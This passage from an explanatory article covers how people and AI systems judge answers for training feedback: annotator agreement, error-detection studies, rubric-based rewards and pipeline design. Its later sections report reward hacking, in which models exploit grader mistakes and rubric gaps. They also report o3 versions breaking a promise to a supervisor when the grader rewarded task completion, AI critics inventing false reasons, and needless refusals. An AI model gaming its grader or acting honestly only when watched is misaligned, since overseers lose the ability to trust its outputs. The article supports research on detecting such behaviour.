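| Score | Assumed share of ratings | Expected raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 59% |
| 2 | 25% | 52% |
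| 3 | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | 12% | 44% |
| 5 | 8% | 42% |

Raw agreement falls steadily even though the annotators recognise good answers as reliably as poor ones. The assumption that poor answers were common is plausible, because some of the models were very small and others had been developed mainly for English. If all five scores were equally common, annotators who were equally reliable at every score would agree 52% of the time at each one, and the decline would be evidence for Son and colleagues' conclusion.

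When testing AI judges, they also excluded answers whose two scores differed by two points or more. This is sensible if those scores came from careless annotators, as some apparently did. But it also removes answers on which careful people might disagree, so an AI judge that does well on the remaining answers may do worse on the disputed ones.

### How accurate are experts on narrow errors?

Experts can be very accurate when an error is clearly defined and the task is short. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReaLMistake, a test built from answers by the AI models GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models wrote maths problems to set requirements, checked claims against evidence, and decided whether factual questions had an answer. Researchers labelled whether each answer contained an error, and a second person verified each label.

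Kamoi and colleagues then tested experts on 35 answers from each of six sets. The experts' average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. This score is calculated like the overlap between two teachers' marks, with the verified labels replacing the second teacher's marks. It measures accuracy to the extent that those labels are correct.

Between 62% and 81% of the answers in each set contained an error, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. Someone who called every answer wrong would have scored about 83, but the experts did much better. The published percentages imply an average kappa of about .88 between the experts and the verified labels, higher than any agreement figure in the table of training labels.

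Kamoi and colleagues chose the tasks to produce this result. They wanted errors that anyone could verify, so they avoided tasks such as summarising, where people must decide which content is important. They also removed the 3.8% of cases that involved subjective judgements or errors of other kinds. The result therefore shows how well people can judge objective errors, but gives little evidence of how many of the faults in an ordinary answer are objective.

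The experts found GPT-4's errors harder to spot than those of Llama 2, the weaker model. They appear to have missed 8 of 66 errors in GPT-4's answers but only about 1 of 86 in Llama 2's.

Even when someone points to a false statement, people don't always recognise it as false. Son and colleagues had a person introduce false information into 88 good answers, changing anything from a word to a whole paragraph. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. In 34 cases (39%), at least one reviewer missed the error. The average reviewer therefore recognised between 61% of the false passages (if all three failed together) and 87% (if only one failed each time). This is fault confirmation, and the reviewers probably did worse than Kamoi's experts because they needed to know the facts. One alteration moved the start of Japan's colonial rule over Korea from 1910 to 1110, which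 almost any Korean would notice, but others were more obscure.

### Errors that labellers overlook

Labellers who only have to choose the better answer may not check the facts. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) found that people notice fewer factual errors in confidently worded answers. Averaging over more labellers doesn't correct this bias.

Suppose answer A contains a false statement but sounds more confident than answer B. Labellers who notice the error choose B, and 60% of those who don't notice choose A. If *n* is the share of labellers who notice, the share who choose A is

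0.6 × (1 − *n*)

which is more than half whenever fewer than one labeller in six notices. If one in ten notices, 54% choose the false answer. With 25 labels, the majority might still favour B by luck, but with thousands of similar comparisons, the reward model will learn to prefer confident errors.

Labellers can also miss a fault because nobody has told them about it. Many of the people who chose between Sparrow's replies had never worked on the rule-breaking task, and its developers suspected that they sometimes unknowingly chose replies that broke the rules. When the developers trained Sparrow only on preferences, people liked its replies more, but it broke the rules more often.

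Training an assistant on human preferences can also make people worse at noticing its wrong answers, because the assistant can learn to be more convincing without becoming more correct.

Asking people to check specific claims gives them a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Sparrow's raters judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the quoted web page supported it. They judged that 78% of the best version's replies with evidence met both criteria. Sparrow's developers stress that such a reply can still be false, since the web page may be wrong. Raters answered a question they could settle from the page instead of one that needed outside research, which probably made the labels more consistent but changed what they measured.

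### Help from AI systems

An AI system can point out faults for a person to confirm. This helps only if the system finds faults the person would miss, and early results were poor. In Son and colleagues' study, all three reviewers recognised the errors in 54 altered answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each identified the false information in only 9 of these. They found most of the rewritten paragraphs but almost none of the 34 changed words.

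The two systems did much better when they saw the altered answer next to the original. GPT-4o found 26 of the errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 32. But GPT-4o also invented a false reason for its choice 13 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 16 times, so anyone who relies on such critiques has to check the reasons too. Translators who saw two versions side by side also marked shared mistakes more consistently. However, users rarely have a nearly identical correct answer for comparison.

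Those errors were planted, but Kamoi and colleagues tested AI systems on errors that other models had made naturally. They found that strong systems were usually right when they reported an error, but missed most of the errors. A 2024 version of GPT-4 found 60% of the errors in GPT-4's mathematical problems, but only 12% in its fact checks and 13% in its decisions about whether questions had an answer. In each set, at least 88% of the answers it flagged contained an error.

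Kamoi and colleagues asked the same AI systems either to detect errors in an answer or to evaluate whether it was valid, with the same definition of an error. Recall, the share of actual errors found, was on average 17 percentage points higher when the systems were asked to detect errors, although the effect varied widely and was very small for the strongest systems. Precision didn't change consistently. So asking about errors can make a judge search more thoroughly or flag errors more readily, at least when the judge is an AI system.

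AI systems have improved since then. The best system in Litvak's 2026 tests found 71 of 100 planted errors. Another AI checker looked for errors already present in published papers. People confirmed most of the errors it reported, but nobody knows how many it missed.

In some tasks, AI systems can also assign labels about as consistently as people. In *PragReST*, a GPT model agreed with the human annotators on types of error about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In the 2026 translation study, however, people's error marks usually overlapped more with other people's than with AI models', especially for rare errors.

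### What people can still check unaided

AI systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and human checking doesn't scale well to work that long. Kamoi and colleagues' annotators spent about six minutes on each case, which averaged about 300 words including the question and any evidence. At that pace, checking 20,000 words of code and explanation from an assistant would take more than six hours. It would probably take longer, because errors in long work can depend on passages far apart.

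People can still check individual results without help if the check is short and they know what to look for. They can run a program with a negative number, compare a quotation with its source or work through one step of a calculation. They can also often learn that the work has a problem by checking a random sample. If 10 of an assistant's 500 factual statements are false, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them about two thirds of the time. But if a single statement contains a fatal error, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it, and the person must also recognise the error.

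## How should a feedback pipeline for AI training use each kind of judgement?

A developer can collect both faults and preferences, because they suit different steps. People or AI systems can search answers for faults separately, and others can confirm what they find. Specific yes-or-no criteria can then rule out unacceptable answers, and comparisons can rank the rest.

### Find, then confirm

Evaluators searching for faults overlook many of them, so a team should keep every report, even if only one evaluator made it. Someone else should then check each report, because many will be false alarms.

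Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a severe fault, such as a dangerous drug dose. A rater who finds 60% of the faults and wrongly flags 3% of the other answers will flag about 41 answers, of which only 12 are faulty. If a second, equally good rater works independently and we count every answer that either rater flags, the two together find 84% of the faults, according to the coverage formula for several referees. They also wrongly flag 5.9% of the sound answers (1 − .97²), so they flag about 75 answers in total, of which about 17 are faulty.

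Three other people then check each flagged answer. They see the suspected fault but not how many raters reported it, and the team keeps the fault if at least two of the three accept it. Suppose each checker accepts 90% of the real faults and 20% of the false alarms. (Translators who reviewed planted false error marks left 13% to 25% of them unchanged.)

| Method | Faulty answers kept, out of 20 | Sound answers wrongly kept |
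|---|---|---|
| One rater | 12 | 29 |
| Two raters, both must flag | 7 | 1 |
| Two raters, either can flag | 17 | 58 |
| Either can flag, then three people check | 16 | 6 |

Requiring both raters to flag an answer removes nearly all the false alarms but loses almost two thirds of the faults. Confirmation removes about 90% of the false alarms and loses hardly any faults. It also takes little extra work, adding 225 short checks to 2,000 full readings.

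The method's main weakness is that searchers tend to miss the same obscure faults, so a real pair would probably find fewer than 17. A person and an AI system may make a better pair than two AI systems, since the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study repeated each other much more than the human reviewers did. Checkers can also share a mistaken belief, which a majority vote doesn't correct.

Raters also miss more faults when faults are rare, as radiologists did. This should affect the checkers less, because more than a fifth of the answers they see are faulty.

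A team can use the same division of labour to decide which faults to look for. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), AI models compared successful and unsuccessful sessions with coding agents and proposed patterns that distinguished them. Experts then merged overlapping patterns, split broad ones and refined the definitions until the list settled at 24 items. Thirteen of the items describe mistakes by the agent, such as skipping tests or repeating an action that has already failed.

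### Screen, then compare

Someone comparing two answers can let a strength make up for a fault, so a clear, friendly answer that gives a dangerous dose might beat a dull, safe one. To prevent this, a developer can set a pass-or-fail minimum standard and compare only the answers that pass. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, sets such a standard, and an answer that commits one of the listed "pitfalls" loses its credit for everything else.

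When a single violation is enough to fail an answer, false alarms add up, as with the 16 questions about harms in chatbot conversations. The floor should therefore contain only a few severe faults that judges can identify accurately, or require confirmation before an answer fails.

The answers that pass will be closer in quality, so labellers will disagree more about which is better. In the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers are one unit apart, one labeller picks the better answer 73% of the time and a majority of three picks it 82% of the time. The developer can save labels by asking two labellers first and a third only if they disagree, which gives the same majority as always asking three. The first two will disagree on 39% of pairs one unit apart but only 9% of pairs three units apart, so most of the extra labels go to close pairs.

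The developer should also record ties and the split of votes. Suppose three of five labellers prefer answer A. A reward model trained on a *soft label* of 60% learns to score A only slightly above B. If the developer records only that A won, training keeps pushing the two scores further apart, so the model learns to treat a near tie as a clear win.

A pipeline can also discard close pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. This removes many unreliable labels, but also the cases that become most common as models improve.

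### Turning criteria into rewards

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer the evaluator preferred but not why. Developers can instead have an AI judge check each answer against specific criteria during training and turn the results into a reward.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI researchers did this for requests that a chatbot should refuse or handle carefully. They wrote simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language", and rules for which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model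 trained on preferences for helpfulness:

total reward = preference score + *w*₁ × *probability*₁ + *w*₂ × *probability*₂ + …

The researchers chose the weights so that better answers score at least 1 point more than worse ones. Suppose someone asks for malware, and the preference model gives 1.0 to a polite refusal, 1.4 to a judgmental refusal and 2.0 to working malware. With a weight of −1.5 for judgmental language and −3.2 for forbidden content, the totals are 1.0, −0.1 and −1.2, which puts the answers in the right order. The preference scores still matter for everything the rules don't cover.

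Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on safety ratings from experienced human labellers. Researchers on the team then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
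| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average of the other two columns. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored higher because it refused far fewer safe requests, although it was slightly less safe. A developer who considers a dangerous answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer the model trained on human ratings.

This experiment compares two ways of teaching a model the same policy. It doesn't show that fault judgements are better than merit judgements, because the labellers also followed detailed instructions about what to penalise. The human ratings left a gap that was hard to notice in advance. Only a third of the safe requests came with a needless refusal as a bad example, and the first model trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the test. The researchers had to add more bad refusals by hand. A rule against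 needless refusals doesn't depend on the mix of examples, because it applies whenever the model produces one.

Rules are harder to write when every question needs its own. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight. With two essential criteria and one of each other kind, the total is 3.9, so an answer that falls into the pitfall but meets every other criterion scores 3.0 / 3.9, or about 0.77. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a simpler version that weights all criteria equally.

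Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Overall, this worked better than adding up separate verdicts. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge saw only a reference answer and 23.9% when it saw neither a reference answer nor criteria. So specific criteria seem to help a judge rate merit too. One general list used for every question did worse than criteria written for each question.

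Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare their method with reward models trained on preferences, but the checklist researchers did. They showed an AI model several answers of varying quality to each request and had it write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. An AI judge scored two new answers on each item, and a program checked items such as whether a required word appears. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score. In the table, Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models trained on preferences.

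| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all instructions followed) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench (instructions followed) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard (general quality) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval (general quality) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

Checklists improved every result, but their advantage was in following instructions. The Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, where a judge picks the better of two answers. These results support using criteria to check whether an answer meets requirements, and using preferences to judge its general quality. In safety tests, checklist scores also predicted the preferable answer much less accurately than either reward model did.

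Checklists of possible failures worked better than checklists the AI model wrote from the request alone, with a FollowBench score of 75.3 against 72.8. But the model saw sample answers as well as the request when it listed the failures, which may explain the gain.

If preference labels already exist, a developer can extract criteria from them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates candidate criteria for each labelled pair and checks whether a judge using them reaches the original preference. The criteria make the reasons for a preference explicit, but they will also reproduce labellers' shared mistakes.

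### Learning from single labels and bad examples

Confirmed faults are labels on single answers, while many training methods need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. It measures how training has changed the probability that the model writes an answer:

*r* = ln(new probability / old probability)

It then compares *r* with a reference point *z*, which represents the average change across the model's answers. Training raises *r* above *z* for good answers and lowers it below *z* for bad ones. The benefit follows an S-shaped curve, the same one as in the Bradley–Terry model:

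value of a good answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*r* − *z*)))

value of a bad answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*z* − *r*)))

The constant β controls how quickly the curve levels off. If β is 1 and *z* is 0, halving the probability of a bad answer raises the answer's value from .50 to .67, and halving the probability again raises the value only to .80. Training therefore puts little further pressure on an answer that the model has almost stopped giving.

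Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO, which learns from single good-or-bad labels, matched or beat a standard method that learns from pairs, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched that method with up to 90% fewer good examples. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to improve factual accuracy, partly because KTO can handle such imbalances. But a search for rare faults yields very few bad examples, which is the opposite imbalance, so a developer should test that case separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues also made their single labels by splitting existing preference pairs, so their results show that a model can learn from verdicts, but not that people give verdicts more reliably than preferences.

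Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, went further and used only bad examples from human labellers. They noticed that the preferred answers in safety datasets were often harmful too, since the better of two harmful answers still gets the label "preferred". Pass or fail verdicts avoid this because labellers can reject both answers. Duan and colleagues also argue that people can identify bad answers more readily, but they cite psychological research on negativity rather than a comparison of labels.

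Training a model only to make bad answers less likely ruins it, because the training includes no examples of what to write instead. Duan and colleagues had the model generate several answers to each prompt, then trained it to make those answers more likely as a group and the bad answer less likely. In tests with about 14,000 training prompts, this produced answers that were less harmful than those from earlier methods and of comparable general quality.

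The method can reinforce unlabelled faults in the model's own answers. It also relies on a model that is already helpful. Cheng's proposal to train mainly on prohibitions would have the same limitation, since something else has to preserve the model's useful abilities.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

Avoiding listed faults doesn't make an answer good. A chatbot that refuses every request gives no dangerous advice and invents no facts, but it isn't useful. Mu and colleagues addressed this by keeping the preference score alongside the rules. When they removed that score for safety-related requests, the model refused slightly more requests that were safe to answer. A rubric can also include strengths, as Gunjal and colleagues' essential criteria do.

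A model's answers can also have faults that nobody has listed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had three strong AI judges compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

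These rubrics listed few faults to check for. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. The result is therefore a reason to list more faults in a rubric. But Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

Developers can add criteria to a rubric when comparisons or sample answers reveal faults or strengths it doesn't cover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training to find these gaps, which improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *DR Tulu* (2025) adds separate lists of strengths and critical flaws, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors.

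How a developer combines criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) faults the usual practice of adding them up, because a model can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and measured its *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

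| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model in the second row replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In the third row, an answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but doesn't tell the parent to seek urgent care. Adding up the criteria gives it a score of 90%. If the urgent-care criterion belongs to a group of four, the answer loses credit for all four and scores 60%.

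Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The final version also lists conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained on it still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because a model can still gain by adding material that earns credit in another group. All these scores come from AI judges, so doctors might not see the same differences.

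All-or-nothing scoring gives a model less to learn from when the criteria are demanding. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, meets all of them only 36% of the time. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model met every expert criterion on 40.4% of tasks, and five models each did so on fewer than 5%. Partial credit gives a weak model feedback on which changes help, so a developer might combine it with a rule that fails any response with a severe fault.

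### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can also learn to exploit its grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that the grader marked as newly met during training. With a weak grader, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, they rejected 15% to 21% throughout.

About a third of the grader's mistakes occurred when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. Short criteria with a single requirement should therefore lead to fewer mistakes. All-or-nothing groups may have the same problem if the grader has to check several requirements at once.

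Even with better graders, a model may come to aim for the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

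| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would favour. More varied training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will favour gets the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims. The problem applies to preference judgements as well as fault lists, since a reward model trained on preferences is also a grader.

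Developers can at least watch for the more visible cases in which a model raises its training judge's scores without improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade the model's answers to unfamiliar tasks every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's don't, the developer should stop training or change the reward. The method also leaves out criteria at random during training, so that the model can't rely on the same ones every time.

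But a second judge can't detect a model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues' test can reveal such a model by changing its beliefs about the grader. The test takes much more work, however, and their results apply only to the kinds of task they tried.

### Checking the raters and the graders

A developer can test raters by planting faults in answers, as the *BMJ* tested its referees, and can measure false alarms by including unaltered copies of the same answers. If raters find 30 of 50 planted faults, estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%.

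Because of the prevalence effect, planting many faults can make raters look better than they are. Adding 50 faults to the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, which already had 20, would raise the fault rate from 2% to about 7%. Adding the same 50 to 10,000 similar answers would raise it only to about 2.5%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the developer should compare them with confirmed faults from real answers.

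The same method can test a reward before any training. For each request that a chatbot should refuse, Mu and colleagues generated an ideal refusal, two refusals with known defects and an answer with forbidden content. They then checked whether the reward ranked the four responses correctly. Gunjal and colleagues altered answers that medical practitioners had approved and found that AI judges of every size tested picked the original more often when they had a rubric.

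The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward.

| Edit | Criteria added up | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1 | +1 |
| Mention a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

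When the criteria were added up into one score, deleting the most important advice changed the score no more than rewording the answer did, and mentioning an extra item more than offset the deletion. A developer who ran this check before training could have predicted much of what went wrong.

The developer should measure agreement separately for each criterion and correct it for chance. The two raters who searched 1,000 answers would give the same verdict on 93% of them, but their kappa would be only .16. If the developer averaged this criterion with nine common ones, the low kappa would hardly show. With a kappa this low, neither rater's flags should go straight into training. The raters' work can still be useful, since together they found 84% of the faults and other people could remove most of the false alarms.

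The developer should count the credit an AI grader wrongly grants separately from the credit it wrongly withholds, because a model can learn to exploit wrongly granted credit. The weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study disagreed with the stronger judges on about 24% of science criteria. In four fifths of these disagreements, the weak grader gave credit that the stronger judges would have refused.

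Rare, severe faults also need a separate count, because they hardly affect an average score. If raters find no severe faults in 300 answers from a new version of a model, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of producing none in 300 answers. If raters catch only 84% of severe faults, the rate could be about 1.2%. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a developer would have to check about 3,000 answers, even with perfect raters.
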